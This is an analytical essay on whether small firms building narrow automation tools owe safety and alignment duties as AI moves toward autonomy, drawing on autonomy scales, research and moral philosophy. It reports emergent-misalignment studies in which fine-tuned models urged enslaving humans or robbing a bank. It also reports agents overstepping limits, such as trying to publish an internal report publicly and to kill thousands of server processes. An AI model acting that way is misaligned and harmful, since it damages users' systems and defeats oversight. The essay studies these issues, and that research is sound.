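# The safety obligations of narrow automation developers in an industry moving toward autonomy

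## The question and the argument behind it

A narrow automation tool is a product sold to do one kind of task in one setting, such as reading invoices or transcribing a doctor's dictation. The firms that make these tools are often small, and public debate about AI safety mostly concerns the few companies that build the most capable models.

The industry around these firms, though, is moving toward autonomy, meaning systems that plan and act on a wider range of tasks with less human approval. This trend raises the question of what safety obligations the small firms have. One answer is that a firm selling invoice software owes its customers a product that works and owes the rest of the world very little. The opposite answer is that the firm contributes to this trend and should therefore build safety practice and alignment work into its development now, before any law requires it. Safety practice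 is what a firm does in its development process to find, limit and report harm from its product. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its designers and users intend, within limits that protect other people.

*Don't just aim for frontier labs*, a 2026 forum essay by a security specialist at a software company, comes close to the second answer. It calls for safety competence in every organisation that adopts AI, and it uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety is finished where the model is made. Much of its evidence comes from older industries such as aviation, where airlines as well as aircraft makers must have safety staff. But an airline's safety staff look after that airline's flights, so the analogy supports only a duty to keep one's own product from doing harm. The argument about narrow-tool firms goes further, because it holds a small firm partly responsible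 for where the whole industry is going.

### Narrow products on general models

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on levels of artificial general intelligence, sorts systems by breadth. Narrow systems handle a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while general ones handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper's narrow examples include the voice assistant Siri and programs that detect abusive comments, and its general examples include ChatGPT. The same model can fall into either category, depending on which tasks one counts. The paper also lists the leading language models of 2023 as narrow for tasks such as short essays and simple coding, at which they already matched the median skilled adult.

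The European Union's AI Act creates a similar complication. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's site, defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. Such a model "displays significant generality" and can go into many different products. A system's "intended purpose", by contrast, is whatever use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An invoice reader can therefore have a narrow purpose but run on a general-purpose model. Older invoice software ran on fixed rules, or on a model trained only on invoices, and could do nothing else. Many firms now send each document to a large model that another company runs, and pay by use.

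*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls the company that builds a general-purpose model the upstream developer. The downstream developer adapts that model by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples) or scaffolding (adding software around the model). The paper's analysis leaves out firms that use a model unchanged, but the distinction isn't sharp, since connecting a model to a company's bank account is hard to describe as using it unchanged.

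It is harder to establish how common renting is among narrow products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, systems that take actions such as changing records or filling in web forms. Nearly all of them ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The Index excludes agents confined to one domain, so the count does not cover narrow tools directly. Among borderline cases, it included Claude Code, which its maker sells for programming, because it can do general work by writing code, but excluded GitHub Copilot as a tool for coding only. The European Commission also expects AI agents to typically contain a general-purpose model.

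When a firm builds a product on a rented model, its own software keeps the product narrow through the instructions it sends the model and the permissions it grants. The firm can widen the product by changing those instructions and permissions, without building a new model.

### Five levels of autonomy

Breadth is separate from autonomy, which is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides autonomy into five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The last column of the table below illustrates every level with the same family trip.

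| Level | User's role | Who does what | Planning a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user directs; the system helps on request | A travel site suggests flights, and the parent chooses and books each one |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any point | The program looks for hotels while the parent picks trains, in a shared itinerary |
| L3 | Consultant | The system leads and asks for preferences | The program plans and books, stopping to ask whether an early start is acceptable |
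| L4 | Approver | The system asks only when stuck or before consequential steps | The program arranges everything and asks the parent to confirm the payment |
| L5 | Observer | The system decides everything; the user can watch or switch it off | The program books the whole trip, and the parent can read a log |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as the developer's choice. They describe how a single agent, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), would behave at each level. A very capable agent can be at L1 if its developer makes it ask before every step. A narrow product can also be highly autonomous, such as a program that only does arithmetic but runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

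Other scales do not let a narrow tool rate as highly autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field's terms and measures, includes one on which a level 1 system can carry out a single automated task and a level 5 system performs all tasks without oversight. A narrow tool scores low on such a scale by definition, even if no one ever checks its work, which partly settles what its maker owes before the question has been considered. The scale from Feng and colleagues keeps breadth and supervision separate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build for themselves, adopts it, as does the Index, where Staufer and colleagues found that one product can span most of the range. HubSpot's Breeze, a builder of business agents, is at L1 to L3 while an employee sets up an agent and at L5 once a change in a database triggers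 it.

Outsiders have few ways to measure the pace of the move toward autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures from one company's products. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came from changes in users' trust and in the product as well as from better models. The share of sessions run without any manual approval was about 20 per cent among new users and above 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions behind them.

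The same data also show that people stayed involved. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, and 73 per cent of the actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' own agents appeared to have a human involved in some way. Software engineering made up nearly half of those actions and finance no more than a few per cent, so this is weak evidence about tools for an accounts department.

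### An invented invoice firm

A hypothetical firm with 20 employees rents a general-purpose model and sells software that reads supplier invoices for other companies' accounts departments. Version 1 picks out the supplier, amount and due date and drafts a payment, which a clerk approves or rejects. Version 2 pays small sums without asking and sends only the larger ones to the clerk. Version 3 also writes to suppliers to propose a discount for early payment and agree terms.

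Version 1 belongs at L1 because no money moves until the clerk agrees, though a clerk who approves three hundred drafts a day with little scrutiny supervises less than the label implies. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about rubber-stamping at L4. Version 2 is an L4 product, though for a single £40 bill it is effectively L5. Version 3 could sit anywhere from L3 to L5, depending on whether it asks the finance manager what terms she would accept. It also does a second kind of task, so the word "narrow" fits it less well. The firm could have built all three versions without anyone deciding to build an autonomous agent, if each was simply meant to meet a customer's request for less clicking.

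### Three things a firm might answer for

Suppose version 2 misreads a decimal point and pays a supplier ten times too much. Here the firm's own product does the harm. Or suppose a fraudster uses the product to do harm, by sending forged invoices for sums just below the threshold at which the clerk sees them. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) calls the first accident risk and the second misuse risk, and argues that both descriptions focus on the last step in a causal chain. It adds structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the conditions under which other people make decisions, even if it works as intended and nobody abuses it. Its example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables, on one disputed reading, pressed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

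For the invoice firm, the structural worry is that if version 2 works perfectly, customers will get used to software that pays invoices without human approval. Rival firms will then drop their own approval steps, and after a few years a human signature will look like a defect in the product. Whether this would happen is debatable, but the responsibility at issue is for the direction the industry takes.

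The law already addresses accidents and misuse, and the AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act also defines "systemic risk", but ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which leaves out the gradual influence of an invoice program.

Answering for a direction also calls for the forward-looking sense of "responsible", in which being responsible means having a duty to bring about or prevent some future state of affairs. A parent is responsible in this sense for caring for a child before anything has gone wrong. When the overpayment goes out and people ask who was at fault, they are asking about what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls retrospective, or backward-looking, responsibility, which it connects with praise, blame and punishment.

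Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, apply the forward-looking sense of responsibility to AI and ask who has a moral duty to guide its development in a beneficial direction. They write mainly about consumers and citizens. They think companies probably cannot bear responsibility in any deep sense, because a company is not conscious and forms no preferences of its own. For practical purposes, though, they treat companies as responsible, much as legal systems do. A firm could have such a duty without deserving blame. Its 20 employees might have a duty to make some effort toward a better outcome even though none of them did wrong in writing version 2.

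### The argument in seven premises

The case for the obligation runs as follows.

1. Narrow automation tools contribute to the move toward autonomy.
2. Those who contribute to a serious, foreseeable risk owe a share of the effort to reduce it.
3. One firm's conduct matters enough to ground a duty.
4. There are useful practices within such a firm's reach.
5. Waiting for the law does not discharge the duty.
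6. Competition does not excuse neglect.
7. Voluntary practice changes outcomes.

Therefore a firm that makes narrow automation tools should build safety and alignment work into its development practice now.

The argument depends on the assumption that the move toward autonomy is itself a serious and foreseeable risk. Otherwise, premise 2 would not apply. Feng and colleagues call autonomy a double-edged sword. They cite concerns ranging from scams and leaked data to a gradual loss of human skills, but they also describe cases in which human intervention would make the result worse.

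If narrow tools contribute nothing to the trend (premise 1), the firm keeps its ordinary duties over accidents and misuse but has no more connection to the industry's direction than a bakery does. It might even deserve credit. The table of AI types in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists "Tool AI", a safety-first category of competent but narrow and controllable agents. By that description, the maker of version 1 is already doing what critics of autonomy want.

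If we reject premise 2 instead, the firm still contributes, but its contribution creates no obligation. The firm could still have self-interested reasons to do safety work, such as keeping its customers, and those reasons would last as long as the customers cared about safety. If the obligation does exist, its size depends on how one divides responsibility among parties with very unequal means.

The firm's size matters most at premise 3. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that, in many situations, a change in one party's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. Replaceability also weakens the premise, because a competitor may build an equivalent product if the invoice firm declines to build version 3. If the premise fails for these reasons, the duty falls to bodies that can act for many firms at once, such as governments and trade associations, and the single firm owes them at most its support.

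A duty must also require something the developer can do. Persson and Hedlund hold that anyone responsible for a matter must have corresponding influence over it. A team of twenty that rents a model cannot rebuild it, and Williams and colleagues observe that downstream developers may lack the access or information to find and reduce the risks of their own changes. If no useful practice is within reach (premise 4), the duty requires either nothing or only that developers not sell certain products.

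Premises 5 and 6 rule out two reasons for setting the duty aside. If the firm may wait for the law, the conclusion loses the word "now", and the firm has only a duty to comply once a statute is passed. If competition excuses neglect, the firm still has the duty, but nobody can fairly blame it for ignoring the duty while its rivals do the same. The market would then be a collective-action problem, in which each firm gains by not contributing although all would be better off if all contributed. Even then, competition would excuse a firm only from costly precautions, and hardly from keeping a log of payments.

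Premise 7 is about what many firms do together, while premise 3 is about a single firm. Voluntary commitments, which are public promises about conduct that no law requires, might spread through the whole industry without slowing the move toward autonomy. In that case, anyone who bases the duty on results has to give it up and would do better to campaign for legislation. Someone who bases it on fairness, or on a refusal to take part in harm, can keep it but must admit that it may achieve nothing.

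## How narrow tools contribute to more autonomous AI

Premise 1 is that narrow automation tools contribute to the move toward autonomy, which could happen in four ways. A tool's maker could give it more autonomy over time. The maker could fine-tune a general-purpose model for a specialty and, in doing so, change the model's behaviour well outside that specialty. Fees and usage data from the tool could help an upstream developer build more autonomous models. Finally, people who use the tool daily could get used to software that acts without them.

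### Products that drop their approval steps

The invoice firm's version 2 removed a step at which a clerk decided. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made a similar change on a much larger scale in 2026. It used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans stopped asking by default on 14 August. A classifier, which is a separate automated check, now reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking about every step. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

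The change puts an ordinary session close to L4 on the autonomy scale. Anthropic's case for it was partly commercial. Users were already approving 97 per cent of requests. Teams that adopted auto mode produced about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Auto mode also made it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours.

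A better model can push a product toward autonomy, because a model that can work for hours is less useful if it has to stop every few minutes for human approval. A firm that builds invoice software on a rented model is therefore tempted to remove approval steps at each new release. Williams and colleagues note that downstream developers can raise risk unintentionally through legitimate improvements to a model's capabilities. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that upgrades are not the only cause of growing autonomy.

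More autonomy did not mean more danger in Anthropic's tests. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than people are in their own jobs. But even if auto mode is safer, it is an example of what premise 1 describes, because the premise is about whether narrow tools contribute to the trend, not whether the trend is dangerous.

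Claude Code is only a borderline case of a narrow tool, so its history is better evidence of the pressures on a product than of how many invoice readers or dictation programs have changed in the same way. A narrow product that does change contributes directly to the move toward autonomy, which consists of many products each dropping some of their approval steps. Version 2 of the invoice software would be one of those products.

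### How training on one task can change others

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the one task a firm expects it to affect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then powered most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the reply contains a security flaw that nothing in the example points out.

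Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version of the study published in *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. When the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, for instance, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

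The 20 per cent figure comes from a small selection of questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives a rate of 5.9 per cent on a larger set. According to the same article, the model refused to provide a napalm recipe but gave malicious answers to innocent questions, such as what to do when bored. A firm that tested its model only with dangerous requests could have missed the problem.

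Several comparison runs helped isolate the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a model trained on the same requests, but with secure code in the replies, showed no misalignment, and that training on only 500 distinct examples had little effect. The team also ran a version in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) says that matched controls in the original finding avoided the effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless asked for code. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also showed the effect, so it was not limited to OpenAI's models.

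Fine-tuning on wrong answers in fields other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models fine-tuned on wrong answers in any of these fields became broadly misaligned, while models fine-tuned on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and subtle errors are also the most likely to survive a firm's check of its training data.

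Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Suppressing it reduced the misaligned answers. They proposed that a model learns many kinds of character from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious one. Other researchers put more weight on the intent that the examples imply, or on the training process, and the dispute remains open.

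### Limits to the finding

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how common the effect is. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open-source models on insecure and on secure code, and repeated the process with a second random seed (which changes the chance elements of training). Only two of the 12 became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The two that did so both times each had more than 200 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

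Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model as training went on. The misalignment appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. Stopping early avoided it and kept an average of 93 per cent of the skill the training was meant to teach. In a second trial with medical data, early stopping prevented a related problem, a spread of untruthful answers, in 67 per cent of cases. They conclude that the effect results from too much training and can be avoided.

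Their size threshold seems to apply to insecure code rather than to bad training data in general. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. More than 40 per cent of its answers were then misaligned, whereas the original model's answers were aligned more than 95 per cent of the time. A firm whose training examples contain bad advice therefore cannot assume that a small model will be safe.

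Researchers also disagree about how easily a firm could repair the damage. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Rao and colleagues obtained a similar result at first. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 examples of sound advice appeared to remove the misalignment, and the model seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and the second round misaligned the model again. A firm that relied on a short round of corrective training could therefore be misled by something as trivial as the length of the answers in its data.

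The broadest comparison so far is evidence that the effect exists, but it casts doubt on the percentages. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a single procedure to compare eight open models and 13 training datasets. They used 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and excluded items on the same subject as the training data. Twelve of the datasets had a matched version with good answers, and models trained on those versions showed almost no misalignment.

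Domingues and colleagues also note that reported rates depend on which questions researchers ask, which language model grades the answers and where they set the cut-off for "misaligned". In their results, models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways. They trained each model only once on each dataset, which is a weakness given how much Schreiber and Goldstein's results varied between random seeds.

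### Specialising on ordinary business data

Nearly all of these experiments used deliberately incorrect training data. The invoice firm would train on real invoices, most of which its customers had processed correctly. Wang and colleagues tried data that people had written naturally and found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When they mixed correct and incorrect synthetic answers, the outcome depended on the proportion that were incorrect.

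Ordinary specialisation can also affect safety, though less dramatically. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) adapted three small models to healthcare, law and finance. Google's Gemma-2 2B lost 5.6 to 6.9 percentage points on a test of truthfulness after training in healthcare and finance, while Meta's Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points in law and finance. Among the models that had safety training, the share of harmful requests answered rose by 3.3 points on average, and by as much as 10.3 points for Gemma in healthcare.

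Paramkusham then tried three ways of preserving safety, and none of them reduced this share in those models. Mixing general safety examples into the training data raised it by a further 9.6 points on average. An early version of his scoring program also failed to recognise refusals that contained a curly apostrophe, which made one model look several times worse than it was. He advises firms to measure again after every adaptation, on several dimensions and with a scoring method they have checked.

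Studies of medical models suggest something similar. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two specialised models with the general Qwen3 models they were built from. The smaller specialised model scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for its general version, and the larger scored 4.85, compared with 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved in one family of medical models, UltraMedical, and declined in three others. Medical training can evidently make a model more or less safe, and a firm cannot tell which has happened from how well the model does its medical work.

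A firm that only sends instructions to a rented model avoids most of this, but not all of it, because it does no fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which bad medical or security examples in a model's instructions, without any training, produced misaligned answers at rates of 2 to 17 per cent.

These fine-tuning experiments show that a narrow change can make a model less trustworthy in ways the firm did not intend, but none of them made a system more autonomous. Such changes matter more as autonomy rises. If a misaligned invoice reader drafts a strange payment in version 1, a clerk has a chance to stop it, but in version 2 a small payment goes out without that check. The results are therefore evidence about how dangerous the move toward autonomy is, but they give little support to the claim that narrow tools drive it.

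### Fees, usage data and practice tasks

The invoice firm pays an upstream developer each time its software reads a document. The developer can spend that income on building the next general-purpose model, which may be able to act for longer on a wider range of tasks. In this way, a narrow product could finance the development of autonomous capabilities that it never offers its own users.

Anthropic, an upstream developer, gets 80 per cent of its business from business customers, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. EMARKETER expects the company to spend much of its recent funding on computing power to meet demand, which could also help it develop new technology quickly. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a page for investors and so a weaker source, names the developer interface as Anthropic's largest revenue channel.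 Other companies' programs, such as the invoice software, use this interface to send requests to the model.

These figures combine firms that build products on Claude with firms that use it for their own work, such as a bank whose staff write reports with it. The share that comes from narrow tools is therefore unknown. It may be modest, because The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* implies that 11 per cent goes to all other AI startups, including those that sell specialised products. But that count would exclude established software companies that have added AI features, and some of them are large buyers.

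Anthropic's income is also spread over many customers, so a firm with 20 employees would contribute very little of it. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that no single customer provided more than 10 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and that the five largest together provided about 25 per cent.

Usage data can have an influence out of proportion to the fees. Anthropic's argument for auto mode relied on its records of what Claude Code users had approved, and their habit of clicking "approve" became a reason to stop asking them. Part of the company's safety analysis used real sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that the company's earlier study of autonomy examined millions of interactions across the public developer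 interface as well as Claude Code. An upstream developer can thus learn how people use other firms' products. Studying usage in this way is different from training a model on it, which customers' contracts may forbid.

A specialised firm might also supply a training environment, a simulated workplace where a model practises a task and receives a score. An invoice-processing firm knows what a forged invoice looks like and which mistakes are expensive, and that knowledge would help anyone training a general model to handle accounts. Any estimate of how much narrow-tool firms contribute in this way would be a guess.

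### Workplaces that stop checking

Finally, customers who see software act correctly hundreds of times check it less, and may then expect other software to act without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the first step, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In the coding study, paid testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Customers behaved similarly. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of the requests, were drifting toward bypassing the checks altogether.

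Users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans for a whole piece of work, but only 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. They seem to save their attention for decisions that look worth it. For the invoice firm, this suggests that people might check one daily summary of unusual payments more carefully than three hundred separate drafts.

Specialised agents have also attempted damaging actions during routine work. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, long-running session, it tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a server cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended model training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped the agent in both cases.

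Other sessions did end in damage. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm, on a scale from 0 to 10, in each session from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A score of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm at least that severe, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Because these sessions had already been flagged, the figures do not measure how often ordinary use goes wrong, and people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who did not. But the rate was higher when a person had been approving actions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human approval, as people actually practise it, keeps a system safe.

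Habituation is therefore well documented within one product, but its spread from one product to another is not. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, but better agents or lower prices could explain that growth as easily as habit. Programmers are also unusual because they can often undo a bad change, while an accounts department may never recover a mistaken payment. Showing that invoice software prepares a workplace for autonomous agents would require comparing offices that had used it with similar offices that had not.

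### The case that narrow tools are harmless

Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, called narrow AI research "certainly ethical", citing mail sorting and spellchecking, which they thought posed no existential risk. They considered research into artificial general intelligence unethical without careful safety design in advance. They were concerned about machines that could match or exceed human abilities in general and then improve themselves, and a spellchecker does not lead to such machines.

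This judgement was reasonable for the software of 2012, when a mail sorter could only sort mail. A firm today might build a mail sorter by sending a photograph of each envelope to a general-purpose model, and the fees it pays for the model would then help fund the kind of research that worried Yampolskiy and Fox. They were also assessing what a narrow system could do by itself. A product can be harmless by itself and still contribute to a trend, so their claim and premise 1 can both be true.

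In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) presents specialised tools as part of the solution. He argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least problematic, such as a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. He wants society to prevent the full combination and focus on developing controllable Tool AI. If he is right, a firm that gives an accounts department a good narrow tool reduces the need for a general agent there, and could slow the trend toward autonomy.

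Aguirre attaches conditions to this. In the *Engineering the future* chapter of Keep the Future Human, he writes that systems with two of the three properties carry higher risk and "will require major efforts to manage". Like a chainsaw, a tool is not inherently safe, but he distinguishes it from a pet tiger. He says people should remain centrally involved and keep the key decisions. If a system does act autonomously, its maker should guarantee limits on what it can do by giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Version 1 of the invoice software could meet the first condition if the clerk actually reads the drafts. Version 2 would need the failure probability, which a firm of 20 people might struggle to produce.

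His proposal also assumes that governments cap the computing power available for the largest models. He expects a cap to lead companies to put their resources into improving and specialising smaller systems. Without a cap, a narrow product built on a rented general model adds to the demand for general models. The invoice firm's payments for the model go to the company that built it, even if the firm calls its own product Tool AI.

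### Which mechanisms hold, and which tools escape them

The evidence that narrow tools contribute to more autonomous AI is strongest for tools that become more autonomous themselves. Anthropic documented this change in a programming agent with dates and usage figures, and any tool that changes this way is part of the trend by definition. The main weakness of the evidence is that one programming agent may not be typical of narrow tools.

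Habituation ranks next. Studies have measured it well within a single product, but none has measured whether it spills over to others. Any firm that rents a model certainly pays its provider, but the importance of that money is hard to judge while nobody knows what share of the provider's revenue comes from narrow tools. The contribution of these tools' data and training environments is even more speculative. Fine-tuning has the best experiments, with matched controls and independent replications, but it ranks last as support for premise 1 because it makes models less reliable without making them more autonomous.

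Some narrow tools do not contribute through any of the four mechanisms. Such a tool runs on fixed rules or on a model that its maker trained only for that task, so no fees or usage data go to a developer of general models. Its maker does not fine-tune a general model or expand what the product may do from one version to the next, and a person makes the decision that the output informs. Examples include a spellchecker that underlines words missing from a stored dictionary, and a medical dictation program with its own speech model, provided that the doctor reads each note before signing it.

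The mail sorter is harder to classify because it works unattended, but its job is fixed and familiar, which gives people little reason to trust software with new jobs. Version 1 of the invoice software does contribute somewhat to more autonomous AI. It asks for approval before every payment, but each document it reads brings in money for an upstream developer, and a clerk who handles three hundred drafts a day may be learning to approve them without looking.

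## Why a small contributor might owe something, and how much

Contributing to a risk does not by itself create a duty to reduce it. A baker whose bread feeds a gang of burglars contributes to their burglaries, but few people would say he owes the victims anything. Premise 2 holds that those who contribute to a serious, foreseeable risk owe a share of the effort to reduce it, so it needs an account of which contributions create that duty. Philosophers have developed several such accounts for other subjects, including wartime bombing, clothing factories and faulty medical machines. These accounts support different duties for the invoice firm.

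### Complicity

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own part makes. Kutz starts from cases in which a group does terrible harm although hardly any member makes a difference to it, such as the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one crew had been absent. A crewman who considered only the difference he had made could conclude that he had nothing to answer for, but on Kutz's view he is accountable because he intentionally took part in the bombing.

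Under Kutz's test, a person takes part if they have a participatory intention, meaning that they intend to do their share of something a group does together. They need not want the harm. A navigator who hates the raid but plots the route so that the other aircraft can find the city has this intention.

The invoice firm's 20 employees have participatory intentions toward their own product. The programmer who writes the payment code and the salesperson who signs up customers both intend to do their part in bringing version 2 to market. If version 2 pays a supplier ten times too much, all of them are accountable for the overpayment under Kutz's principle, including the salesperson who never saw the code.

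The principle is much harder to apply to the direction of the industry. The employees are trying to sell invoice software, not to do their share of making the world's software more autonomous, and their rivals are trying to take their customers. The competitors' separate decisions add up to a trend, but they are not carrying out a joint plan.

Some firms would come closer to having a shared project. Suppose the invoice firm joins an upstream developer's partner programme, advertises itself as part of the shift to finance departments without clerks, and designs version 3 to fit. It has then adopted a shared project, as its own sales material shows. Kutz also recognised that some serious harms have no shared project behind them, such as the pollution caused by many drivers who never coordinate. The move toward autonomy resembles that case more than the air raid, and Kutz's account of such cases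 is more tentative.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrongdoing and know, or should know, that they are doing so, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's intention. They discuss aid agencies in the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The agencies wanted to feed refugees, but men who had taken part in the genocide controlled many of the camps and lived off the same supplies.

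Lepora and Goodin also treat complicity as a matter of degree. They consider how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for the contributing act, how much that act contributes, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The size of a contribution depends on factors such as how central it is, how close it is to the wrong in the causal chain, whether it is reversible, and whether the contributor helped plan the wrong.

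The invoice firm scores low on most of these factors. The industry's direction does not depend on it, it had no part in planning that direction, and a software update could restore the clerk's approval. But it does act voluntarily, and by late 2026 it could hardly be unaware that other developers are removing approval steps from their products. An upstream developer whose default settings reach thousands of products would score much higher.

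Complicity also requires someone else to commit a wrong, and it is unclear what that wrong would be. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, for example, it had test results in which the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Someone who thinks upstream developers are careful will see no recklessness for the invoice firm to be complicit in, so complicity supports premise 2 only as far as the case against the larger companies is sound.

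### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young developed her account in response to campaigns against sweatshops, first in articles such as *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) and then in the posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model, and thought that blaming the party at fault tends to absolve everyone else. In the clothing trade, the model covers the factory owner who locks the fire exits but misses the retailers, shoppers and officials whose lawful, ordinary conduct keeps dangerous factories in business.

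Structural injustice, as Young described it, arises when many people, most of them following accepted rules, together sustain processes that leave large groups open to domination or deprivation. In her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to those processes shares a responsibility to change them. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking and does not imply blame. People can meet it only by acting with others, because no one can change a structure alone.

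This would give a shopper and a multinational retailer the same kind of responsibility. Young offered four parameters to help each of them work out what to do about it: power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

Power is a party's influence over the process. The invoice firm has almost no power over how general-purpose models develop, but nearly complete power over whether its own product consults the clerk. A leading laboratory has a great deal of power over both its models and the products it builds on them.

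Privilege is how much a party gains from the current process. Young thought that people who benefit have a special responsibility, partly because they can often change their habits without serious deprivation. The firm gains from cheap access to a capable model, which lets 20 people sell a product that once needed a much larger team. But if it has two months of cash left, it cannot give up much of that gain.

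Interest is a party's stake in change. Young held that garment workers, though victims, share responsibility for improving their own conditions because nobody has a stronger interest in doing so. In the invoice trade, the clerks and suppliers have such an interest. The firm does too, because a scandal at a rival could scare the firm's customers away from automated payment.

Collective ability is access to organisations that can already act together, such as the unions, churches and student groups that took up the sweatshop cause. A firm that belongs to a trade association for accounting software can propose a common rule on when a person must approve a payment, whereas an isolated firm would have to find allies first.

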